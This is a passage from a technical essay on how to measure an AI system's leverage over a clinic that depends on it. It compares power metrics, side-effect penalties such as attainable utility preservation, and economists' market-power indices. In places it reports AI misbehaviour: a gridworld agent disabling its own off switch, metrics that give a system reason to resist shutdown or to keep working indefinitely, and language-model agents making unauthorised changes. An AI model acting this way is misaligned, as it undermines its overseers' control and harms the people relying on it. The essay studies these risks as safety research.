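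When an agent has many partners, Li and Dennis average each partner's power, and leave open whether this is the best way to combine the numbers. If one supplier has a power of 10 over the clinic and nine others have none, the average is 1, the same as if each of the ten had a power of 1. The average therefore hides the kind of concentration that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

### What people can achieve with an AI system's help

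Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to increase people's power, so they measure what people can achieve instead of what others can do to them. The calculation begins with the probability C(g) that a person would attain a goal g, which counts for less if the goal takes longer to reach. The person's power in bits is then

power = log₂ of the sum over all goals g of C(g)²

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so with two such goals they have 1 bit. If they have only a 50% chance of attaining whichever of the two they aim for, the sum of the squared probabilities is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and their power is −1 bit. Squaring the probabilities gives extra weight to goals that people can reliably attain.

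Heitzig and Potham combine different people's scores by giving the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting of their formula, if two people have 1 bit each and one falls to 0, no gain for the other can make up for the loss.

They calculate each probability assuming that the AI system will follow its actual policy. If that policy is to help reliably, the help counts as part of the person's power, even if the person could not manage without it. There is a good case for this, since a lift that always works does enable a wheelchair user to reach the upper floors, even if there is no other way up.

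But it also means that the metric can miss dependence completely. Suppose the clinic has eleven possible goals: getting a value of at least 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. As long as A serves, the clinic can attain all of them at every stage, so its power stays at log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits if we ignore discounting. If A's service then improved from 10 to 11 while the staff lost their skill, the clinic's power would rise.

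Heitzig and Potham mention that a system that does research to help people might produce findings that only the system can understand and use directly. People would gain some power, but the system might gain more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people's power was also growing.

#### The failure hedge

For designers who want to limit dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if, at each step, it might stop working, either temporarily or permanently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A fails on a given day and the clinic has to use its fallback. The expected value at stage 1 is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9, and the other stages are calculated the same way.

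| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's power if A never fails (bits) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Clinic's power with a 10% chance of failure (bits) | 3.43 | 3.36 | 3.19 |
| Clinic's expected value with a 10% chance of failure | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.0 |

If p is the probability of failure, the expected value is

(1 − p) × V(with) + p × V(without) = V(with) − p × withdrawal loss

The hedge therefore penalises withdrawal loss, with p as the size of the penalty. When A can do nothing worse than refuse and the clinic can switch suppliers the same day, the formula is the same as Li and Dennis's, with p in place of λ.

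The choice of p can change what the system does. Suppose at stage 2 A could raise the value of its service from 10 to 10.5 by taking over work that keeps the staff in practice. The staff would then lose their skill, and the clinic would have no fallback. If A maximises the clinic's expected value, it compares 10 − 4p with 10.5 − 10.5p, and leaves the work to the staff when p is above about 7.7%. Setting p at 5% instead of 10% would therefore leave the clinic without a fallback.

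A system that really failed on one day in ten would be a poor product, so a designer who chose 10% would probably be exaggerating the risk on purpose. There is some justification for this, because the operator might also threaten to withdraw the service, and a realistic failure rate would not account for that. But with an exaggerated rate, A would turn down improvements that would benefit the clinic on most days.

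The length of the imagined failure matters too. If the staff could relearn their skill in 90 days, a permanent failure would eventually leave the clinic no worse off at stage 3 than at stage 2. A system that planned only for permanent failure and gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present would have little reason to stop the staff from losing their skill, while one that planned for short outages would have much more.

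Heitzig and Potham also describe a stronger hedge, in which the system plans for a small probability that it will become corrupted and try to minimise people's power. This would discourage it from putting itself in a position to do serious damage, so the hedge covers sabotage as well as withdrawal. They have not tested either hedge, and leave experiments to a companion paper. Without a hedge, the same metric gives a system some reason to resist permanent shutdown, because people would lose its help.

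### Advice that people stop checking

In Oberman's model, a system that can only give advice gains power as a person becomes more likely to follow the advice. The model also describes how this probability, ε, changes from one message to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how much a message increases the person's reliance on the system, and δ (delta) is how quickly that reliance fades. Each message has less effect as ε approaches 1, because there is less independent behaviour left to replace. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, finds they are usually right, and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone.

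Suppose each message increases reliance (ε) by η = 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, and reliance never fades. A person who begins by ignoring the advice will follow it half the time after 69 messages. If reliance also fades at a rate of δ = 1%, it never rises above η/(η + δ) = 1/2.

The value a person can guarantee falls as ε rises, but their actual results may not get worse. In Oberman's example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they always do the hard task. With advice, they can guarantee only 1 − ε, but they still get 1 every time if the system always recommends the hard task.

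A message can therefore increase reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway. A safety check that tested only whether each piece of advice changed the person's behaviour would miss this reliance, however much it grew.

Oberman divides the person's loss into what they have already lost through past advice and what they can no longer guarantee from now on, then subtracts a credit for any help the system actually gives. The two losses need different remedies. For example, someone who has spent their savings on bad advice will not get the money back by starting to ignore the adviser.

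The guarantee depends on how often the person follows the advice, not on what alternatives they have. Suppose that at stage 1 a false report from A would do 30 worth of harm if the clinic's doctors acted on it. If they check nine reports in ten and catch every error in those they check, a false report does 3 worth of harm on average. If they come to check only one in ten, the average harm rises to 27. The clinic's withdrawal loss is 1 in both cases, since B is still available. Li and Dennis's measure would register the clinic's increased exposure to sabotage, but withdrawal loss would not.

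In practice, unchecked advice and dependence may well grow together, because doctors who stop checking advice also stop exercising the skills they would need without it. Oberman's model leaves out this loss of skill. It also leaves out people who use advice without obeying it, such as a driver who takes an unexpected instruction to turn as a sign of traffic ahead and chooses a third route.

### Data, baselines and blind spots

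The models differ most in what they assume the other party will do. Heitzig and Potham assume the AI system will follow its actual policy, while Oberman assumes it will give the worst advice it could. Li and Dennis take the difference between a partner's normal behaviour and its worst single action.

| Model | What the modeller needs | Baseline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichman and Demazeau | Each agent's goals, plans, abilities and resources | The agent acts alone | Amounts, and the loss of one supplier among several |
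| Grossi and Turrini | Each player's preferences over outcomes | j makes a different choice and nobody else does | Whether there are alternatives to j |
| Ben-Naim and Lorini | Each player's goals and what each controls | b does its worst and everyone else helps | Amounts, unless there are many goals, and unwilling helpers |
| Li and Dennis | Everyone's strategies and a simulator that can go back in time | j acts against i for one step | Long withdrawals, and whether the danger is refusal or sabotage |
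| Heitzig and Potham | A model of the world and of how people pursue many possible goals | None, or occasional failure with the hedge | Missing fallbacks, unless there is a hedge |
| Oberman | How often people follow advice and how quickly this changes | The system gives the worst possible advice | Lost skills, and alternatives to the adviser |

The veto definition is probably the easiest to apply to a real clinic. A manager would need a list of who else could read the scans and how many each could take, which is also most of the information needed to estimate withdrawal loss. Modeling everything the clinic might want, or simulating every hostile action open to its supplier, would be much harder.

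Of the three numerical models, only Li and Dennis's comes with experiments on trained agents, all in a few simple games and a small simulated kitchen. None of the three measures leverage, because none includes a demand. They measure what a person could lose or still achieve, but not what the person would concede to avoid the loss.

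## Do side-effect penalties notice when people lose alternatives?

A designer might try to protect the clinic's alternatives without measuring dependence at all. A *side-effect penalty* reduces an AI system's reward when its actions change the world, compared with a baseline such as the system doing nothing. If the loss of B or of the staff's skill counts as a change, A has a reason not to cause it. (Li and Dennis's penalty has a different purpose, since it trains an agent to limit the power that others have over it.)

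### How the penalties work

To keep a robot that is carrying a box from breaking a vase in its path, Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from its reward:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

where λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. At a suitable λ, the robot walks round the vase, because the detour costs little, but a robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs.

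The three best-known penalties measure the deviation differently. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

average over y of max(reachability of y from the baseline state − reachability of y from the present state, 0)

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and two co-authors proposed, uses a list of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task and may even be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

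sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it started with action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer usually divides the sum by a scale, such as the total the agent could achieve on all the goals after doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as much as losses. Turner's reason is that if it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve.

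The *future-tasks* method pays the agent for what it could still do afterwards. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the bonus in a world without chance events is

β × average over goals i of min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

where β sets its weight, n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach goal i from the present state, and m is the number it would need from the baseline state. The agent earns nothing extra for being able to do more than it could have done from the baseline. In such a world, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

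All three methods need a baseline. The starting state is the simplest, but it makes the agent responsible for everything that happens later. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. An agent that has to keep the world as it was takes the sushi off the belt. The *inaction baseline*, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start, avoids this because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But if an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt, the intact vase differs from the baseline, where it breaks, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

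The early experiments used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. Turner tested attainable utility preservation on five of them, each designed to test for one side effect. With the stepwise baseline and a model for looking ahead, the agent avoided all five side effects. Five random auxiliary goals were enough. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it took a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its own off switch.

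### Three events at the clinic

For A, doing nothing means refusing to serve. Both inaction baselines therefore describe how the clinic manages without A, and so does the clinic's fallback. The two baselines differ in whether A refuses from the start or only from now on.

The clinic can lose an alternative to A in three ways. In a forced closure, B is short of money at stage 1 and will close tonight unless the clinic sends it today's scans, so B closes if A serves the clinic today. In an independent closure, B closes because its owner retires, whatever A does. In a loss of skill, the clinic is at stage 2, and the value of the staff's work falls by 0.06 each day that A serves, because they get no practice. After 100 such days, it has fallen from 6 to 0. On days when A refuses, the staff read scans and their skill stays the same.

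If the state records only whether A read the scans, every penalty is zero for all three events. A can still serve or refuse after each one, so what it can reach or achieve hasn't changed.

The result is different if the state also records who reads the scans when A refuses. A still has two outcomes and a POWER of 2/3 at both stage 1 and stage 2, but attainable utility preservation compares the stages one goal at a time. A goal that favours B does worse after B closes, and one that favours the staff does better. On average, each random goal's attainable utility changes by

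2 × (3/4 − 2/3) = 1/6

where 3/4 and 2/3 are the averages for the best of three and the best of two random rewards. So a penalty on changes in A's own attainable goals need not stay at zero when A's POWER does. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about empowerment, which stays the same if an agent loses one reachable state and gains another.

A designer can tie the penalty to the clinic's dependence by adding the auxiliary goal of maximizing the value the clinic gets from anyone but A. A would pursue this goal by refusing to serve, so the goal's attainable utility per day is the clinic's fallback. The unscaled penalties for this goal alone, before multiplying by λ, are as follows.

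| Event | What the state must record | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced closure of B | Whether B is open | 3 every day | 3 every day | 3 once |
| Independent closure of B | Whether B is open | 3 every day | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of skill | How well the staff read scans | Rises to 6 every day | Rises to 6 every day | 0.06 a day, 6 in total |

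Both inaction baselines penalize A for forcing B out but not when B's owner retires. This is reasonable if the aim is to hold A responsible for what it does. But in both cases the clinic's fallback drops from 9 to 6 and A gains the same leverage, so a penalty of zero is not evidence that A's power over the clinic has stayed the same.

### Does slow loss escape a step-by-step comparison?

The stepwise baseline does count a slow loss of skill, since 100 daily penalties of 0.06 add up to the full 6. But A weighs each day's penalty against what it earns for that whole day. Suppose A earns 10 for every day it serves, and λ is 5. If serving today would force B to close, A would get 10 − 5 × 3 = −5, so it refuses for a day and B survives. If serving makes the staff lose a little skill, A gets 10 − 5 × 0.06 = 9.7, so it serves every day until they have no skill left. A therefore keeps B open but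 lets the staff lose their skill, even though losing the skill lowers the clinic's fallback by 6 and losing B would lower it by only 3.

A larger λ would not help much. It would have to exceed 167 to protect the skill, and then A would never serve while the staff had any skill to lose. The inaction baseline is harsher because it penalizes the same loss again every day. With λ at 5 and a year left, A would do best to refuse to serve until the last 33 days. These problems arise partly because the staff in this example can't keep their skill while A does most of the work.

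Suppose instead that the staff keep their full skill unless they go 100 days in a row without reading a scan. The stepwise penalty is then zero for the first 99 days and 6 on the hundredth. A would get 10 − 5 × 6 = −20 by serving that day, so it refuses. The staff then practise and the count starts again, which is roughly what a sensible manager would arrange.

Delayed effects are harder to penalize correctly. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A penalty can cover such effects with *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after its present action. The agent then receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gets the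 same penalty whether or not it closes the door, and it has no reason to go back and close it.

The same could happen at the clinic. Suppose the manager cancels a course on A's first day at stage 2, and the staff need that course to keep their licence to read scans. The licence will lapse in 90 days unless A asks the manager to restore the course. With rollouts, A is penalized for the lost licence on the first day and gains nothing by asking later. Attainable utility preservation would even penalize A for asking, because it penalizes gains in the clinic's fallback as well as losses. With the inaction baseline and a loss-only penalty, A would have a reason to ask, because the manager would not have cancelled the course if A had refused from the start.

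Rollouts can also underestimate damage that builds up over many days. They simulate a future in which A stops after today and the staff go back to reading scans and lose no more skill, but A's actual policy is to serve again tomorrow. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. They suggest predicting the future under the agent's current policy.

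### Which losses matter?

Unless the designer specifies what people need, a lost fallback counts like any other lost state. For example, relative reachability with γ at 1 might be applied to a case with four possible results: A reads the scans, B does, the staff do, or nobody does. If B is forced to close, A can no longer bring about one of the four results, so the penalty is 1/4. The penalty is the same if the staff lose their skill, although the clinic's fallback then falls twice as far as when B closes. It would also be 1/4 if A could no longer produce one of four file formats that nobody used.

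Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This would solve the problem with file formats, but not the one with substitutes. If a supplier just as good as B stayed in the market, the clinic's fallback would remain at 9 after B closed, but a weighted penalty would still count the full weight of "B reads the scans" against A. A goal such as "the clinic gets as much value as possible without A" avoids this, because its attainable utility depends on the best remaining alternative.

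Turner answers the demand for human values by arguing that goals often depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor. The success with five random goals supports this for the gridworlds, where a crate stuck in a corner or an early shutdown affects many goals at once. But B's closure affects only goals that depend on who reads the scans, and a random list might contain few of them.

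Lindner and colleagues show that a penalty that measures only the size of a change can favor a more harmful one. In their example, an AI system running a chemical plant is penalized for every kilogram of waste, so it chooses a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, enough to prevent this might shut the plant down. They think auxiliary goals could distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste, but regard the choice of goals as an open problem.

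### When the penalty makes an agent interfere

A penalty can also protect alternatives too strongly. If its baseline is the starting state, A incurs a penalty of 3 a day after B's owner retires, so A has a reason to keep B in business. If the clinic decided to move its scan readers to other work, A would have a reason to obstruct that too, even if the manager had weighed the risk and thought it worth taking.

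Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say an agent has an *interference incentive* if, with the task reward removed, it could collect more of the bonus by departing from the baseline policy. They prove that the future-tasks bonus creates no such incentive in a world without chance events, provided the baseline runs from the start. In the sushi test, the exact version interfered in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. A version that approximated the bonus with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. In their hardest side-effect puzzle, this version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

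Chance complicates the choice of baseline. If B has a 10% chance of closing by itself, the right comparison depends on whether it was going to close this time. A simulation can repeat the same random events with and without A, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

Counting gains as side effects discourages A from disabling its off switch, but it also discourages A from helping the clinic find alternatives. Suppose A could convert the clinic's old records into a format that a new supplier could read, which would raise the clinic's fallback from 6 to 9. Attainable utility preservation would penalize A by 3 for this, as much as for forcing B out. Relative reachability would not penalize A for the gain.

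Doing nothing also becomes a worse baseline as the clinic grows more dependent. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is safe for a cleaning robot, but not for a system driving a car on a motorway. At stage 3, if A refuses to work, no scans are read. If A carelessly lost half the scans, the clinic would still be better off than under the stepwise baseline, so a penalty that counted only the clinic's losses would be zero.

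### Penalties based on other people's future

Heitzig and Potham's objection that these penalties take the agent's perspective had a precedent. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticised earlier methods for counting only the agent's own future abilities, and proposed rewarding an agent for how well others can do after it has finished. When the agent reaches its final state s′, it receives

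α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function giving the future reward that somebody else can expect from s′, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's future reward. One variation uses the worst V instead of the average. Another replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

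Alamdari and colleagues tested the approach in a gridworld where agents need a key to enter a factory and make a box, and there is only one key. In one experiment, with α₁ set to 1, two agents work at the same time, and the first also receives α₂ times the second agent's reward.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
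| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. A little concern for others made a large difference here because the first agent gave up little to avoid the side effect.

The original version, in which the agent finishes before others act, suits the clinic well because the clinic has to manage without A once A has finished. Its future value per day is then its fallback, which is 9, 6 or 0. Suppose the clinic will operate for 1,000 days after A stops, and ignore discounting. A's penalty for forcing B out would be 3,000 × α₂, which is more than the 10 it earns that day if α₂ is above 1/300. The penalty for each day of lost practice would be 60 × α₂, so A would protect the staff's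 skill only if α₂ were above 1/6. The version in which everyone acts at once would not penalize either loss while A kept serving, because the clinic would still receive 10 a day.

Alamdari and colleagues list the two-stage set-up as a limitation, since real agents rarely finish before others begin. The set-up is an advantage for measuring dependence, but if other people's future without the agent is bad enough to have a negative value, the agent can put off the penalty by never finishing. A could then have a reason to keep working because the clinic would be in trouble without it.

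The method also doesn't distinguish A's effects from those of other events. The clinic's future value falls when B's owner retires, so A may have a reason to intervene. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent that cares a lot about a gardener builds a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. They also don't resolve where realistic value functions would come from or how to compare rewards between people.

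*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to agents that serve people with different values. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines imagined value functions with the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only losses. Such an agent would not be penalised for the retirement of B's owner, but it could still let the staff gradually lose their skill.

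### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent work on agents built from language models mostly tests for side effects directly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The apparent success may reassure the user, who then has no reason to look for the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and measures how often they do more than the user authorised. For each task, a program compares the agent's changes with a list of permitted ones. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before acting. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate in successful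 runs was 4.1%.

A list of permitted changes works well for files and calendars, but it would miss all three events at the clinic because A only reads scans, which the clinic has authorised it to do. The test also doesn't measure how much harm an unauthorised change does, so it couldn't distinguish the loss of a fallback from a misplaced comment on a ticket.

Penalties can still change how these agents behave. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents did each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty for that harm reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks in which agents did favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the agent's own attainable utilities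 with scores from outside overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. One such overseer could score each proposed action by what the clinic would have left without A, as long as somebody kept the overseer's estimate of the staff's skill up to date.

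## What can measures of market power contribute?

Economists have long measured *market power*, a seller's ability to profitably charge more than competition would normally allow, or to offer worse terms. Sellers have this power over buyers who lack good substitutes. Competition authorities estimate it when they decide, for example, whether two companies may merge. A's leverage over the clinic also comes from a lack of good substitutes, so the same tools might detect it.

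Some of the tools use prices. Suppose A costs 40 a day to run and charges the clinic 40. The clinic's value of 10 is what remains after it pays this fee.

### Market shares

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 100² = 10,000 for a market with one supplier and 10 × 10² = 1,000 for a market with ten equal suppliers. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) says that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has kept these guidelines for the sake of stability.

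A reads every scan at all three stages, so the clinic's index is always 10,000 when it is calculated from shares of the work. Those shares leave out who else could read the scans. An economist could use shares of capacity instead. If A and B can each read 100 scans a day and the staff can read 60, the index rises from 3,491 at stage 1 to 5,313 at stage 2 and 10,000 at stage 3. This version reflects both losses, but it treats a scan read by the staff as equal to one read by A.

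When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. Wohlleben finds that a rule based only on this rise may predict better than the 2023 thresholds whether a merged firm will raise its prices. But suppose A bought B at stage 1 and closed it. B has no share of the clinic's scans, so the index would not rise (2 × 100 × 0 = 0), even though the clinic's withdrawal loss would go from 1 to 4. To catch this, an authority would have to notice that B is a potential supplier, which the guidelines cover separately.

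### Prices and costs

The *Lerner index* compares a seller's price, p, with its marginal cost, c, which is the cost of supplying one more unit:

L = (p − c)/p

With strong competition the price is close to the cost and the index is close to 0. A firm that maximises its profit sets its price so that

L = 1/e

where e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If a 1% rise loses the firm 4% of its sales, it does best with an index of 1/4.

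A charges exactly what it costs to run, so its Lerner index is 0 at every stage. It could charge more, because the clinic would accept any increase smaller than the clinic's withdrawal loss. The highest fee the clinic would accept is just under 41 at stage 1, 44 at stage 2 and 50 at stage 3, which would give indices of about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.20. The index measures the market power that a seller is using. An economist would have to know what the clinic's fallback is worth to find out how high the index could go.

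A high index can also mislead. Training an AI model costs a lot, while answering one more question costs little, so a developer must charge well above marginal cost just to recover its investment. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use a median gross margin of 73% for AI models. Yet they estimate that, under most assumptions, two leading developers' 2025 revenue minus the cost of running their models was less than the value those models lost as rivals overtook them.

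### What counts as a substitute?

Anyone who calculates market shares has to decide which products belong in the market. Authorities often use the *hypothetical-monopolist test*. They imagine that one company controls a group of products and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small but significant and lasting amount, usually 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products for the increase to be profitable, the group is too narrow, and the authorities add those products.

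A 5% increase would add 2 to A's fee. At stage 1, the clinic would then get 8 from A and 9 from B, so it would switch to B, and the market must include B. A company that controlled both A and B could raise both fees by 5%, because the clinic would still prefer 8 from A to 6 from its staff. At stage 2, A could raise its own fee by 2 and keep the clinic, so A has become a market by itself. The same is true at stage 3, so the test detects the loss of B but not the loss of the staff's skill.

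The test can also go wrong if the price is already high. In 1956 the US Supreme Court counted other wrapping materials as substitutes for du Pont's cellophane. Critics replied that some customers considered these materials only because cellophane was so expensive, and economists now call this error the *cellophane fallacy*. If A charged 49 at stage 3, a further 5% increase would drive the clinic away, and leaving the scans unread would look like a good substitute for A under the test.

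A *diversion ratio* shows where customers go when they leave:

diversion from A to B = sales that move from A to B / all sales that A loses

If A withdrew at stage 1, all 100 scans would go to B, a diversion ratio of 100%. At stage 2, 60% would go to the staff and 40% to nobody, and at stage 3 all would go to nobody. The share that goes to nobody is a useful warning sign, but the ratio doesn't show how much worse the second choice is. At stage 1 it would be 100% whether B was worth 9 to the clinic or only 7.

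### Indispensable suppliers

Electricity is expensive to store, and people hardly use less of it when the wholesale price jumps. A power company with a small market share can therefore have a lot of market power on a hot afternoon. Suppose ten equal power stations can produce 105 megawatts between them, and demand is 100. The HHI is only 1,000, but if one station shut down, the others could produce only 94.5 megawatts and some customers would lose power.

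Economists at California's grid operator introduced the *residual supply index* in the early 2000s to deal with such cases:

residual supply index of A = capacity of everyone except A / total demand

If the index is below 1, buyers cannot meet all their demand without A, and economists call A *pivotal*. Each power station in the example has an index of 0.945.

At stage 1, B can read 100 scans and the staff can read 60, so A's index is 160/100 = 1.6. It falls to 0.6 at stage 2, when A becomes pivotal, and to 0 at stage 3.

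| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI, by scans read | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| HHI, by capacity | 3,491 | 5,313 | 10,000 |
| Lerner index at the present fee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest market under the 5% test | A and B | A | A |
| Diversion to nobody if A withdraws | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Residual supply index of A | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Withdrawal loss | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The residual supply index doesn't depend on A's fee, its past behaviour or its share of the work. It can also show that A is indispensable to a group of customers even when no single customer depends on it much. Suppose again that ten clinics use A at stage 1 and B has room for only two of them. Each clinic, calculating the index for itself alone, would get 1.6. Together, the ten clinics need 1,000 scans read, but B can read only 200 and the staff 600, so the index for the group is 0.8.

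The same calculation works for suppliers further up the chain. If A and B both run on one company's computers, that company has an index of 0.6 at stage 1, because only the staff could carry on without it.

### The market for AI models

Most of the recent public evidence on AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Buyers can change models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues point out that the data omit large companies with negotiated contracts, as well as consumer products such as chatbot apps. OpenRouter's customers are probably less dependent on any one supplier than most business users are.

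#### Concentration

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, reports that the largest supplier on this marketplace had 19% of usage and that the HHI was about 1,150. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports an HHI of 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. It puts OpenAI's share at 34%, which alone adds 34² = 1,156 to the index, more than the other study's total. It calls the market "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 guidelines, when the threshold for high concentration was 2,500. The threshold is now 1,800, so the market is still highly concentrated.

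The answer also depends on the task and on who counts as one supplier. Using OpenRouter data for 2025, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) finds that a few companies dominate translation, programming, legal and health-related tasks. *Artificial Intelligence* reports an index of around 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025, but about 5,539 in 2026 when it groups producers by country.

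A market can have many suppliers while each customer uses only one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. If a firm splits its work 90 to 10, the HHI for that firm alone is 90² + 10² = 8,200, however many companies compete for its business.

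*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses this kind of pattern to justify a theoretical model with only one supplier, on the grounds that many business customers have built their systems around one provider. But a customer can use only one supplier without needing it, as the clinic at stage 1 shows.

#### Switching

Customers on OpenRouter do switch models. Zhang and colleagues followed model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that a leading version typically lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, but its share fell by three quarters in the four weeks after its successor came out. A leading version's share of programming halved in about nine weeks and its share of role-play in 29, while its share of translation did not fall.

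It is less clear how much of this movement is between companies. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took work from older versions of Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer models from rivals account for about four fifths of the share that a leading version loses in a year, and newer models from its own developer for between a tenth and a third. These estimates come from different calculations, so they need not add up to 100%. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues also estimate that buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a change in the market. Whether buyers switch companies or only versions matters for dependence, because they cannot fall back on an older Sonnet if Anthropic withdraws.

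Cheap models are not always close substitutes for expensive ones either. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) separated open models, which anyone can download and run, from proprietary ones. When the price of one product rose by 1%, use of other products in the same group rose by 0.126% on average, and use of products in the other group rose by 0.008%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49. Lisk allowed for only these two groups, so the data may contain other divisions that matter as much.

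Switching AI providers can take much more work outside marketplaces like OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists users' chat history and the effort of connecting coding tools to a company's systems among the obstacles to leaving. These obstacles are not prohibitive. The paper mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save several million dollars. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching can become harder even while prices fall, because services that store a customer's memory and documents are difficult to move.

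The same survey gives a real case like B's at stage 1. Chinese companies have reportedly kept their prices in line with DeepSeek's since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek. An alternative can evidently limit a supplier's power over customers who don't use the alternative, and an economist who looked only at those customers' usage would miss this effect.

#### Sensitivity to price

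If customers could leave easily, we would expect a small price rise to drive many of them away. The estimates differ mainly because they compare different things.

| Source | Comparison | Fall in use when the price rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter study | Different models | 0.05–0.07% |
| Lisk | Groups of each company's models, over 27 weeks | 0.78% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model versions of similar ability | About 0.7% |
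| Demirer and colleagues | Companies that host the same model | Slightly over 1% |

The first figure, from OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2026), is a correlation and probably far too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Lisk's estimate depends on how much AI use he assumes takes place outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller market raises it from 0.78% to 1.10%. Demirer and colleagues used a more convincing method, based on day-to-day price differences, but they measured how readily customers change hosts while keeping the same model.

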